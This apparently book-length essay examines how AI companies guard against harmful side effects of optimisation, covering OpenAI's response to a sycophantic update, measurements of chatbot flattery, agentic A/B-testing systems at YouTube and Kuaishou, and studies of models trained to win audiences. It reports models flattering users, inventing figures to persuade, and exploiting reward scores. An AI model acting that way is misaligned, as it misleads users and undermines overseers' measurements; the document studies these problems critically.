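In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. The areas it named were hallucination, deception, reliability and personality. It also promised to stop a launch based on proxy measurements or qualitative judgement, even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI's testers can object even when every metric is satisfactory, whereas Airbnb's reviewers step in after a metric has breached its threshold. Spotify's rule has a margin that anyone can check, but OpenAI did not specify how serious an objection must be or who may overrule it, so its promise depends on managers' willingness to accept a delay.

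OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve its A/B tests. For some updates, it planned an early phase in which volunteers try the model and comment on it. Volunteers are not typical users, but after the average A/B tester had liked HH, the most vocal users recognised its fault within a weekend. Experts told Fortune (2025) that small adjustments might help but a full solution would require larger changes to how companies develop and train models.

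OpenAI has visibly kept some of its other promises. It had said it would announce even subtle updates, and in January 2026 it announced a change to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. In August 2026 it revised the Model Spec to clarify what a model should do when a user's question rests on a false premise, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI has also added metrics for harms that came to light after the failure. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to help ChatGPT respond to people in distress. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reports 65 to 80 percent fewer inadequate responses. It also added tests for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which makes them demanding but ties them to failures it already knew about.

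### A self-harm score that fell before a launch

An update in August 2026 shows how OpenAI uses such tests when they conflict with evidence from live users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the one it would replace in ChatGPT. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, in which the simulated user tries to provoke bad replies, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7 to 90.1 percent. The drop was statistically significant and meant that unacceptable replies had tripled.

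OpenAI launched the update. It reported seeing no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm in online experiments, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the simulations disagreed with those experiments. It had some reason to trust the online result, because it had chosen unusually difficult cases for the simulations. The online tests also covered the harm in question, unlike the A/B test of HH.

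But "no increase observed" is the weaker of Spotify's two standards, and it is least reliable for rare harms. In late 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose an update raised that share by a fifth. An A/B test with 100,000 people in each group would find about 70 people with such signs in one group and 84 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Among 800 million weekly users, the same rise would mean 112,000 more people showing possible signs.

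Offline tests concentrate on hard cases partly because an ordinary sample contains so few of them. A company may lose the benefit of testing those cases if it lets an A/B test that shows no problem outweigh a worse offline score.

The safety sections of the GPT-5.6 document cover mental health, emotional reliance and hallucination, among other subjects, but none is devoted to sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model because of its behaviour before the company's own staff use it. OpenAI introduced these evaluations after a security incident, as part of its safeguards against models that take harmful actions on their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* estimates the probability and severity of harm from biological and other weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, but does not include sycophancy among these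 categories.

### Independent measurements of flattery

Outside researchers have tested OpenAI's newer models. *FIGS* (2026) put eight models through 390 conversations designed to invite sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved validation. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, failed 27.4 percent of the conversations that invited sycophancy. When the researchers added an instruction to put accuracy first, its failure rate dropped to 3.1 percent.

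The same instruction made Astra worse at giving people validation they deserved. Its failure rate on those conversations rose from 0.9 to 15.5 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.9 to 25.5 percent. A company that added only a sycophancy score to its guardrails could pass by making its chatbot cold, so it would also need a score for deserved validation.

Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 models from 17 companies on decisions such as how to invest or how much money to share. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial inclination than against it, and they found no significant trend since 2024. This suggests that the reforms after HH have not removed ordinary one-sidedness. But the measure covers only the first reply, and in *FIGS* 94 percent of the sycophancy failures came later in the conversation.

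A sycophancy score is itself a proxy for harm. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, advice from ordinary, mildly sycophantic chatbots brought the choices of people with opposite inclinations 0.22 standard deviations closer together. These chatbots flattered people but also gave them useful information. With more sycophantic chatbots, the effect almost disappeared. An average like this is reassuring about everyday advice, but it shows little about the few users who become delusional or dependent on a chatbot.

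An average can also hide subjects on which sycophancy is more common. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic analysis that found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance. The rate was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality. Results may also depend on how researchers access a model. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) put the same 1,000 prompts to models from four companies, both through their chat websites and through their interfaces for programmers. Social sycophancy differed between the two, so a test run through the programmers' interface may misjudge what ordinary ChatGPT users see.

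### How far human review can serve as a guardrail

Human reviewers can notice a fault before anyone has defined it, as the Model Behavior team did with HH. But one success does not show how reliable they are. It would help to know how often testers also felt uneasy about updates that turned out well.

Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80 percent of the bad updates and 30 percent of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 27 good ones. Fewer than one in four objections would be right, and a manager who had overruled several without consequences might start to ignore them. Ignoring them would be a mistake if a bad update did far more damage than a short delay, which is likely for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Further testing is often a sensible response to an objection. Testers could describe what bothers them, and analysts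 could check whether it appears in a larger sample of conversations.

Reviewers can miss problems too. They cannot easily reproduce what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day. They also get used to the current version, much as an A/B test uses it as the baseline. Their tastes may differ from those of users, some of whom were fond of GPT-4o's manner. When OpenAI prepared to retire the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported protests from people who found its successor cold, although only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day.

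Time is the greatest limit on careful checks. If each check takes four hours, 1,000 variants would need 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. OpenAI avoided this by giving its testers only versions that had already scored well. In April 2025 it chose those versions by their intelligence and safety scores, which had no obvious tendency to favour flattery. If a company used user approval to shortlist from thousands of variants, it might eliminate the frank ones before a reviewer saw them.

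AI raters could take over some of the work. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* reports that when three language models applied the questionnaire, all three reliably distinguished very sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones. Such raters could check thousands of conversations cheaply. However, they would assess only the behaviours on the questionnaire, so a company would still need people to spot faults that nobody had thought to include.

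## YouTube and Kuaishou: AI agents that propose and test changes

OpenAI's testers could spend hours on each update because they saw only a handful of versions. In 2026, teams at YouTube and the Chinese video company Kuaishou described systems that test more variants than people could examine that closely. The systems are made up of agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do next and uses software tools to do it. The agents propose changes to how the product recommends videos or goods, implement them, and learn from A/B tests on live users. People choose the metrics, and some steps still need their approval.

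### YouTube's fast and slow loops

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that improve the model YouTube uses to rank videos. Training a new version takes hours, but finding out whether it serves users better takes days or weeks, so the system searches at two speeds.

The fast loop works offline, on logged data. Its agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs or score finished models. The slow loop runs once a day. Its agent ranks all the variants so far, starts live experiments on the most promising and ends experiments on those that have dropped out of the top group. The agents share a journal of past changes, offline scores and live results, so the fast loop can avoid kinds of changes that score well offline but have failed with users. In an offline comparison, an agent that could see the full history found much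 better settings than one that had to propose 70 ideas without it.

The team used to run between 1 and 10 experiments a week, and each took an engineer hours. The agents run about 100 a week with no engineering time per experiment, and the language model cost about $20,000 over six months. These figures are rough, and Wang and colleagues do not separate live experiments from offline training runs.

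### Rewriting the reward

A ranking model learns to maximize a reward, a number computed from users' actions, such as clicking on a video or watching it for a long time. The reward is a proxy for users' satisfaction. Some of YouTube's offline agents change the model's structure or how it learns, but one rewrites the reward formula.

Agents that change only the model can compare versions by their prediction errors, but this doesn't work when the reward changes, because some rewards are easier to predict than others. For example, a model that predicts only clicks will look more accurate than one that predicts clicks and satisfaction. The reward agent instead checks how well a model's scores agree with some desirable behaviour, such as long watches.

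The agent looks for ideas by querying user logs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, it tests the hypothesis that sharing is associated with longer viewing by comparing the watch time of shared and unshared videos. This comparison has the same weakness as Microsoft's data on crashes and cancellations, since people may share the videos they would have watched longest anyway. The live experiment gives some protection, because a reward based on a misleading correlation will probably fail to raise YouTube's north star metrics.

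The agent could use about 100 signals, including watch time, survey responses and retention. Its final version multiplied the existing formula by a new factor that indicates whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The new reward beat the one that engineers had designed. Wang and colleagues write that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success", but this overstates its authority, because people still choose the north star metrics that determine whether a new reward is better.

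However, those metrics are not an independent check, because the search has already been trying to raise them by the time engineers review a variant at the end. The system gives live results to both agents, and in one case it tuned four settings of the reward from live results alone. OpenAI had a similar problem when it judged its sycophantic update partly by the kind of rating it had used in training.

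### A guardrail written into a prompt

YouTube puts its guardrails in the slow loop's instructions. The published prompt tells the agent to rank the variants likely to do best and to "Keep Metric#3 ≤ +1%". Wang and colleagues do not name the metric, which is presumably one that should stay low, such as a cost.

This instruction is looser than Airbnb's or Spotify's rules. Before a variant has run live, the agent can only guess its effect on the metric from similar variants in the journal. The prompt also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the measured effect or to the whole confidence interval. If the metric rose by 0.8 percent, with an interval from −0.4 to +2.0 percent, the variant would pass if the limit applied to the measured effect but fail if it applied to the whole interval. A language model may also not follow the instruction, and Wang and colleagues describe no conventional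 code that enforces it. The last safeguard is therefore the engineers, who supply the initial research idea and review the live metrics before launch.

The system's published discoveries come from two surfaces, or places in the product where recommendations appear. The table gives the measured effects with their 95 percent intervals.

| Change | Effect on YouTube as a whole | Effect on the surface |
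|---|---|---|
| New learning algorithm | +0.06% [0.03, 0.09] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
| Training four times faster | −0.01% [−0.05, 0.03] | +0.06% [−0.02, 0.13] |
| Training twice as fast again | +0.01% [−0.03, 0.05] | +0.09% [0.04, 0.15] |
| Gated network structure | +0.06% [0.02, 0.11] | +0.14% [0.08, 0.21] |
| Refined gates | −0.02% [−0.05, 0.01] | +0.12% [0.05, 0.19] |
| New reward formula | +0.05% [0.02, 0.08] | +0.17% [0.13, 0.22] |
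| Retuned reward settings | +0.05% [0.01, 0.08] | +0.21% [0.13, 0.29] |
| New learning algorithm (other surface) | +0.03% [0.01, 0.05] | +0.16% [0.06, 0.26] |
| New network structure (other surface) | +0.08% [0.04, 0.13] | +1.10% [0.98, 1.22] |

On the YouTube-wide metric, these gains were on average larger than those from 64 percent of the launches that engineers had made by hand in the previous six months. On the surface metric, the figure was 73 percent. The intervals are very narrow, so a guardrail measured this precisely would reveal a loss of 0.1 percent.

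But the results include no guardrail metric, so readers cannot tell whether Metric#3 came close to its limit. The refined gates raised the surface metric by 0.12 percent without a detectable gain for YouTube as a whole, so they may have drawn activity from other parts of the site, just as a box on MSN's home page can take clicks from the box next to it.

Wang and colleagues do not report how many experiments produced these nine results, which matters most for the weaker ones. A YouTube-wide gain as clear as the one from retuning the reward would appear by chance in a few of every thousand live tests of changes with no effect. At 100 such tests a week, one such gain would appear every two or three weeks. The same change's effect on its own surface is about five standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation even after thousands of tests.

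### From 374 ideas to 10 launches

Kuaishou's AgentX handles every step from idea to launch recommendation. One agent proposes changes, a second writes the code, and a third runs the A/B test and judges the result. *AgentX* reports on three weeks in which three copies of the system worked on Kuaishou's main video feed and its life-services business.

| Stage | Main feed | Life services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
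| Ideas proposed | 361 | 13 | 374 |
| Ideas approved | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Variants tested on users | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Variants fit to launch | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The approval step rejected 268 ideas, but hardly any because they might do harm. In 65 percent of cases, another experiment or a holdout group was already using the setting the idea would have changed, or the setting belonged to a different part of the traffic. In another 14.5 percent, the idea needed data that Kuaishou's systems did not yet supply. Weak hypotheses, guardrail risks and likely null results together accounted for 1.2 percent, or about three ideas.

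People still approve ideas from a shortlist, create each experiment on Kuaishou's testing platform and authorise the wider release of the experiment's settings. Even so, each copy of AgentX kept about 12 experiments running at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer. About 5.1 percent of engineers' ideas led to a launch, compared with 2.7 percent of AgentX's. But AgentX tested so many more ideas that it still produced 3.7 times as much extra app time per week as an engineer.

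The eight main-feed launches raised the time people spent in the app by a cumulative 0.561 percent. If Kuaishou added up the separate estimates, this total is probably too high, because AgentX selected the eight from 95 variants partly for their high measured gains. Even if none of the 95 had any effect, two or three would probably show a significant improvement by chance. AgentX also requires a minimum gain, but a lucky result can meet that requirement. A long-term holdout group that received none of the eight changes would give a better estimate of the total.

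The rules for analysing a test also leave some room for luck. AgentX can extend an inconclusive test, move the observation period when data are missing and choose between statistical methods according to the data available. Each option has good reasons behind it, but unless Kuaishou fixes the conditions in advance, these options create the same kind of opportunity to find a convenient result as Meta's ABTest Agent did.

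### Guardrails merged into an exchange score

Kuaishou designed AgentX's guardrails to avoid rejecting too many good changes. Each business area has its own guardrail metrics and thresholds, and an experiment is checked mainly against those of its own area, plus a few company-wide stability metrics. AgentX then combines several business objectives into a "lifetime-value exchange score", which lets a gain in one offset a loss in another. A fall in a single guardrail metric doesn't automatically stop a launch.

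Most thresholds are signals for review. AgentX blocks a change that causes severe damage. If the damage is moderate, it escalates the change to people, who can grant an exception if the gain is large enough. It monitors some other metrics without blocking or escalating changes because of them.

Testing one combined score produces fewer false alarms than testing each metric separately. If a company watches ten independent metrics and raises an alarm whenever one falls significantly, a harmless change has a 2.5 percent chance of setting off each alarm and a 22 percent chance of setting off at least one (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If the company tests only the combined score, the chance is 2.5 percent. Over 100 harmless variants, reviewers would have two or three false alarms to investigate instead of about 22.

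The drawback is weaker protection against damage to a single metric. Suppose a change lowers one of the ten by three standard errors and leaves the others alone. A separate test of that metric would detect the loss about 85 percent of the time. In a score that gives the ten metrics equal weight, the same loss is less than one standard error, and a test of the score would detect it only 16 percent of the time. If another metric improved by three standard errors, the score wouldn't change.

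A combined score is better at detecting small losses spread over many metrics, so Kuaishou's approach is reasonable for that kind of harm. If all ten metrics fell by one standard error, the combined test would catch the change 89 percent of the time, slightly more often than ten separate tests and with far fewer false alarms. But a company usually adds a guardrail to protect something specific, and the exchange score combines several guardrails into something like a weighted OEC. How well it protects each metric then depends on the exchange rates, which *AgentX* does not publish, just as Amazon's formula depended on the price it put on an unsubscribe.

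Guardrails that cover only one business area protect teams from each other's changes less well than Airbnb's were meant to. At Kuaishou, shopping, advertising and live streams compete for the same users' attention, and a change to one can damage another without breaching any of the first area's guardrails. The company-wide stability metrics will catch only some of these cases.

The exception path is open to variants with large measured gains, but when many variants are tested, the largest gains are the most likely to have been inflated by chance. Reviewers may therefore accept real damage for a benefit that partly disappears after launch. A second test before granting an exception would reduce this risk.

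Kuaishou may apply stricter rules in some cases. When a variant is tested on both of Kuaishou's apps, the published instructions require the agent that monitors tests to reject the variant if it breaches any guardrail on either app. *AgentX* does not explain how this rule fits with the exception path.

### How failed tests steer later proposals

Most of AgentX's tests fail, and the system records the cause of each failure, such as a gain too small to be significant or damage to a guardrail metric. It also records the stage of the ranking process that the variant changed, its objective, the users affected and the method used. The agents look up these records before proposing new ideas.

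Suppose AgentX tries to appeal to people who seldom open the app by promoting certain videos at an early stage of ranking, and retention falls. The system then marks that combination of users, method and ranking stage as high-risk. Later proposals tend to avoid it, so fewer users are exposed to similar mistakes. Teams of engineers often lose such knowledge when people leave. But the system records only the damage it measures, so a variant that raises watch time while making the feed less trustworthy is recorded as a success, and the agents may build on it.

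*AgentX* describes a case in which the system learned from a disappointing test of a signal called post-consumption value. It combines what people do after watching a video, such as sharing, saving or replaying it. AgentX proposed to multiply each video's existing ranking score B by a factor that grew with this value P:

new score = B × (1 + βP)

where β sets the strength of the effect. Watch time rose by only 0.021 percent, which was not statistically reliable. The number of active devices fell slightly, as did several measures of variety. The system concluded that the signal was too noisy, since people also share and replay bait and low-quality viral videos.

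In the next version, AgentX used a base score aimed at watch time, varied β with how active each user was and replaced P with

G(P) = max(P − τ, 0)

so that only videos above a threshold τ received a boost. Watch time rose by 0.071 percent, and the user-experience guardrails reportedly stayed stable, though *AgentX* gives no figures for them and does not return to the measures of variety.

AgentX calls the threshold a quality gate, but it filters videos by the same signal that bait can inflate. Suppose P is 0.4 for a useful video and 0.9 for a bait video, and τ is 0.3. The first formula gives the bait video 2.25 times the useful video's boost, and the second gives it six times the boost (0.6 against 0.1). The gate removes weak signals, which may explain the better result, but it doesn't distinguish good videos from bait. The agents described the danger correctly, but none of the reported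 metrics shows whether they dealt with it.

AgentX also revises its agents' instructions. It tries the old and new instructions on the same past tasks and adopts the new ones only if a language model scores their results higher. In one run of five revisions, the score of the agent that proposes ideas rose from 75 to 98 percent of the maximum. This score is another proxy, because it measures how well a proposal meets a list of requirements before anyone has tested it on users.

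### Putting a price on guardrail losses

A separate Kuaishou system, which Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, tested on short-video shopping, searches a library of past experiments for ideas that might suit a new goal. It proposes a strategy, tests it and uses the result to propose the next one. To compare strategies, it computes a utility:

U = Σ wⱼ ρⱼ Δⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −ρₖ Δₖ)

The first sum covers the core metrics the company wants to raise, and the second the guardrail metrics. Each Δ is a measured percentage change, w is the metric's weight, and ρ is a number from 0 to 1 for confidence in the measurement. The term max(0, −ρₖ Δₖ) is zero when a guardrail metric improves and positive when it falls, so improvements add nothing to the total and declines subtract λ times their weighted size.

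Unlike in AgentX's exchange score, a gain in one guardrail metric can't offset a loss in another, because guardrail gains don't raise utility. A large enough gain in sales can still offset any guardrail loss. With all weights and λ equal to 1, a strategy that raised sales by 8 percent and cut sales from live streams by 2 percent would have a utility of 6, higher than that of any strategy the system tested.

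Another problem is that the confidence weight, which keeps the system from pursuing uncertain gains, also shrinks uncertain losses. If ρ is 0.5, a measured loss of 1.1 percent in a guardrail metric is penalized only as much as a certain loss of 0.55 percent. A guardrail loss is therefore penalized less when it is measured on too few users. By contrast, greater uncertainty makes Spotify's non-inferiority tests harder to pass.

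Jiang and colleagues also apply guardrails as hard constraints before a test, when language models discard any proposed strategy they predict would violate critical limits. Human experts look for risks to the technical system but don't change the strategies or judge their benefits, so nobody in this process is asked whether a strategy is good for shoppers.

### Five strategies in eight days

The system tested five successive strategies, each on 10 percent of live traffic against a control group of the same size. The table shows the measured effects in percent, along with those of a strategy that human experts tuned for 14 days. The last column applies the utility formula with every weight, every ρ and λ set to 1, because Jiang and colleagues do not publish their values.

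| Strategy | Sales | Watch time | Live-stream sales | Platform sales | Platform orders | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' final version | +2.68 | −0.09 | −0.64 | +0.40 | +0.03 | 1.95 |
| Agent 1 | +1.12 | −0.07 | −1.25 | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.54 |
| Agent 2 | +2.57 | −0.03 | −1.14 | −0.12 | −0.09 | 1.20 |
| Agent 3 | +2.90 | +0.09 | −0.11 | +0.64 | +0.18 | 2.79 |
| Agent 4 | +3.25 | +0.02 | +0.29 | +0.31 | +0.03 | 3.25 |
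| Agent 5 | +4.83 | +0.08 | +0.81 | +0.19 | +0.29 | 4.83 |

The second strategy raised sales, but its estimates for all four guardrail metrics were negative. By the fourth strategy, all four estimates were positive. The fifth also had positive estimates, and it raised sales the most, by 4.829 percent. Jiang and colleagues describe this as "positive gains across all guardrail metrics".

The confidence intervals do not support that description, because every guardrail interval for the fifth strategy includes zero. The same is true of the other five strategies, so a company that checked only for significant harm would have passed all six, including the second.

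A non-inferiority test can tell them apart. The next table gives the lower end of each guardrail's 95 percent interval. With a margin of 0.5 percent, a strategy passes only if all four lower ends are above −0.5 percent.

| Strategy | Watch time | Live-stream sales | Platform sales | Platform orders | Passes all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' final version | −0.26 | −1.99 | −0.26 | −0.31 | No |
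| Agent 1 | −0.20 | −2.60 | −1.04 | −0.21 | No |
| Agent 2 | −0.20 | −2.51 | −0.78 | −0.41 | No |
| Agent 3 | −0.08 | −1.57 | −0.03 | −0.14 | No |
| Agent 4 | −0.10 | −0.78 | −0.19 | −0.22 | No |
| Agent 5 | −0.08 | −0.43 | −0.38 | −0.01 | Yes |

Only the fifth strategy passes, so there is good evidence that it didn't reduce any of the four metrics by more than 0.5 percent during the test. That is more useful than knowing the estimates were positive, but it doesn't show that any of the metrics improved. With a margin of 0.25 percent, the strategy would fail on both live-stream and platform sales.

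The 0.5 percent margin is only an illustration, because Jiang and colleagues did not set a margin before the test. The experiment was also too imprecise for a margin this small. The interval for live-stream sales extends about 1.24 points either side of the estimate, so a strategy could pass only if its measured effect was above +0.74 percent. A strategy with no true effect on live-stream sales would pass about 12 percent of the time. The fifth strategy passed narrowly, with an estimate of +0.81 percent. This may have been a real improvement or a lucky result, and repeating the test on more users would help to show which.

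The increase in sales is more certain, with an interval from 2.38 to 7.27 percent, but the comparisons between strategies remain uncertain. If the tests were independent, the fifth strategy's lead over the experts' version was only about 1.1 standard errors, and its lead over the fourth was about one. The system took eight days instead of 14, but the experiment doesn't establish that it found a better strategy.

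The fourth strategy raised orders by a statistically significant 2.2 percent. The fifth raised them by only 1.1 percent, with an interval that includes zero. If sales and orders cover the same purchases, most of the fifth strategy's extra sales came from people spending more per order, about 3.7 percent. They may have found better products, or the feed may have steered them towards more expensive ones. Data on later returns or complaints could help distinguish these explanations, but the published results include neither.

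### Vetoes, critics and a ratchet

Other companies have built similar systems but divide decisions between AI and people differently. NetEase, a Chinese games company, uses one to improve recommendations in its gaming-community app. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026) explain in *AutoLR* that the system proposes changes, writes the code and tests them offline. Engineers then choose which variants to try on users, and human reviewers decide which to launch.

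AutoLR's offline guardrails use conventional code to discard any variant that lowers a protected metric by more than its allowance, however large the gain elsewhere. This means a language model can't override a limit or trade one metric for another. The drawback, as with Spotify's launch rule, is that more good changes fail by chance.

Zhang and colleagues found a different problem in 1,586 offline evaluations. When a variant's score improves enough, the system keeps the change and builds later ones on it. A single lucky evaluation can therefore change the baseline for all later comparisons. The researchers call this the "KEEP ratchet" because accepted changes always look like progress, whether or not they are.

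Suppose a change has to improve the score by 0.001 to be kept, and chance alone makes measured differences vary with a standard deviation of 0.0006. About 48 of every 1,000 changes with no real effect would be kept. AutoLR had an optional check that raised the threshold when scores were noisy, but it was switched off. The company's live tests and launch review limit the damage, so Zhang and colleagues think the main risk is wasted effort. The moving baseline also lets small permitted losses in a protected metric add up, as they can under Spotify's margins.

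Zhang and colleagues also describe PILOT, another system from 2026. A language model can propose a change, but conventional software makes the statistical decisions, including whether the evidence is sufficient, and handles permission checks and lasting changes.

Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles and videos, uses agents to tune the weights and thresholds in its ranking process. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the task as maximising the main metrics while keeping secondary ones above fixed levels. In practice, a "critic" agent reviews the proposals before a person approves the A/B test. Wu and colleagues say the critic checks guardrails, but its published prompt mostly covers typing errors, stated goals, explanations and variety among the proposals. One set of changes raised a measure of variety in the feed by 3.43 percent and two engagement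 metrics by 0.21 and 0.29 percent. Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results and no figures for the secondary metrics.

*MLE Agents* (2026) describes a system in which people keep more control. They set the objective, redirect the agents' search, review the final model and run the live experiment. The agents improved a search-ranking model, and search volume rose by 0.23 percent. That figure needs the same caution as the number of queries at Bing. In *RecEvolve* (2026), people have a more distant role as "strategic observers" of agents that continuously improve a model for selecting items to recommend.

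### The missing count of blocked variants

The published rates are high for single teams, but Microsoft as a whole was already testing faster in 2016. However, the number of experiments AgentX was running rose from 15 to 60 over the three weeks.

None of these accounts reports how many tested variants the guardrails stopped. Wang and colleagues list only successes. AgentX's 90 unsuccessful variants include some that failed to improve anything, and *AgentX* does not count the causes separately. In a smaller study of new ranking models, also described in *AgentX*, 22 variants reached live tests, five gave positive results and two were approved for launch. Guardrails may have stopped some of the other three with positive results, but the paper does not give the reasons.

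NetEase comes closest to an answer. Its records show that guardrails blocked some variants whose main score was high enough, but the records are incomplete for one feed and missing for the other, so Zhang and colleagues decline to estimate an overall rate. Airbnb's older counts of escalated and stopped changes reveal more about its guardrails than any of the newer papers do about theirs.

Without such a count, a clean set of launches is hard to interpret. If guardrails stopped none of 100 variants, the agents might have learned to avoid harm, or the thresholds might be too loose to catch it. If guardrails stopped 40, they would clearly be having an effect, but the company would also want to know how many similar variants had passed by chance. Kuaishou would need to count exceptions too, since a variant that breached a guardrail and launched anyway looks like any other success in its published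 totals.

The papers also do not measure long-run effects. A/B Agent's five rounds took eight days, and AgentX's trial lasted three weeks. YouTube's system aims at long-term satisfaction and waits for slower metrics than the other two, but its published results do not include months of follow-up after a launch or a comparison with a long-term holdout group. At their current rate, YouTube's agents could run well over 1,000 experiments in the time that one of Google's long-term advertising studies took.

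None of the three systems reports a measure of quality from outside its own portfolio. YouTube's agents can include survey responses in the reward, but a survey that the search can optimise is no longer an independent check. An independent check might ask a random sample of users to compare the feed before and after a year of launches, using questions that the agents had never seen and that were not in their journal.

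## Experiments on language models optimised against several scores

Researchers who train language models can optimise a model against some scores and then use a different one to check whether its output has really improved. YouTube's and Kuaishou's published results lack such an independent measure of quality.

### Models trained to win sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products listed on Amazon, short speeches for American political candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

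For each item, a model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 audience members with different biographies, each of whom chose one version. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the version that got more votes. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

To look for side effects, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, check the messages for particular faults, such as figures that were not in the source. The table shows results for the second method. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 percent means no gain.

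| Task | Model | Win rate | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.66% | 4.79% |
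| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Populist language also became more common in the election speeches, rising from 26.7 to 29.9 percent for Qwen and from 23.0 to 25.0 percent for Llama. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product listing did not mention that material. In a post about a bombing, a trained model raised the death toll from 78 to 80.

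The paper's abstract gives relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute changes. It also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods. Each rate in the table is based on 1,024 messages, so the 14 percent rise is an increase from about 23 misleading pitches to 27, which could easily be chance. The increase in Qwen's posts with unsupported figures, from 17 to 49, is too large to put down to chance. But on the same task Llama's count fell from 80 to 57 while its win rate rose, so winning an audience did not always require more false content.

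Every prompt told the model to stay faithful to its source. The instruction did not prevent the increases, but El and Zou trained no models without it, so their experiment cannot show how much it helped. YouTube also puts a guardrail in a prompt, but its engineers review live metrics before a launch. El and Zou's training penalised a false claim only if it put the audience off.

Members of the simulated audience had little chance to object to false claims because they could not look up a product or remember a bad purchase. Some of the biographies belonged to fictional characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described only by traits such as age, education and income. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language still rose on average. However, unsupported figures in election speeches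 showed no average change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

In a test with 38 people, participants chose the trained Llama model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasion seems real. The test did not measure whether buyers would later feel misled.

The automated checks were also narrow. The disinformation check detected only new numbers, so it would miss a false claim that added none. Human reviewers examined 20 messages per check and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for four of the five checks and on 16 for the fifth, unsafe encouragement.

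### Stopping before a score becomes misleading

El and Zou rewarded popularity alone, but other researchers have trained models on several scores at once, which is closer to how a company uses a metric portfolio. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One score measured how closely the line matched the wording of a real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for human judgement, they used an average of several other automatic measures of the text's quality and variety, which they did not use in training.

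When Moskovitz and colleagues trained the model on either score alone, the score kept rising, but the held-back measure rose at first and then fell. This is called over-optimisation, and they named the turning point the proxy point. Because the scores were correlated, training on one also moved the other, so the best levels for the two together differed from the proxy points found separately. A limit that suits a metric on its own may therefore be wrong when the metric is used with others.

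The usual way to combine scores is to add them with fixed weights, which keeps rewarding a score after it has passed its proxy point. Moskovitz and colleagues instead kept the model as close as possible to its original version while bringing each score to a threshold. In simplified form, training maximises

closeness to the original model + Σ μᵢ (scoreᵢ − θᵢ)

where θᵢ is the threshold for score i and μᵢ is a weight that changes during training. The weight rises while the score is below its threshold and falls when the score is above it. In the most successful version, the weight could become negative, so training pushed a score back down if it went too high.

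This version did better on the held-back measure than fixed weights, even though the researchers had used an equal number of preliminary runs to choose those weights. It was also more stable when they trained for three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10 percent too low stopped progress early, and setting them 10 percent too high brought back over-optimisation.

Moskovitz and colleagues also tried a version that set only minimums, as guardrails do. It did slightly worse, possibly because the intent score kept rising past its proxy point. A product team could do the equivalent of their better method by giving no credit for watch time beyond some level. Netflix's bands for streaming hours are a mild form of this.

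To find a proxy point, though, a company needs some access to the quality it really cares about. Moskovitz and colleagues found that querying their held-back measure occasionally during training was enough to adjust the thresholds within a single run. Any estimate of the point is uncertain, so *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which applies the method to a single score, estimates it several times and uses the most cautious value. A company could use regular user studies in a similar way, but it would have far fewer results to work with.

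### When several measures share an error

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate a reply. Every reward model makes mistakes, so in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested whether five would be harder to exploit than one. They used a much larger "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They also reversed a quarter of its judgements in some of the training data to imitate disagreement between people.

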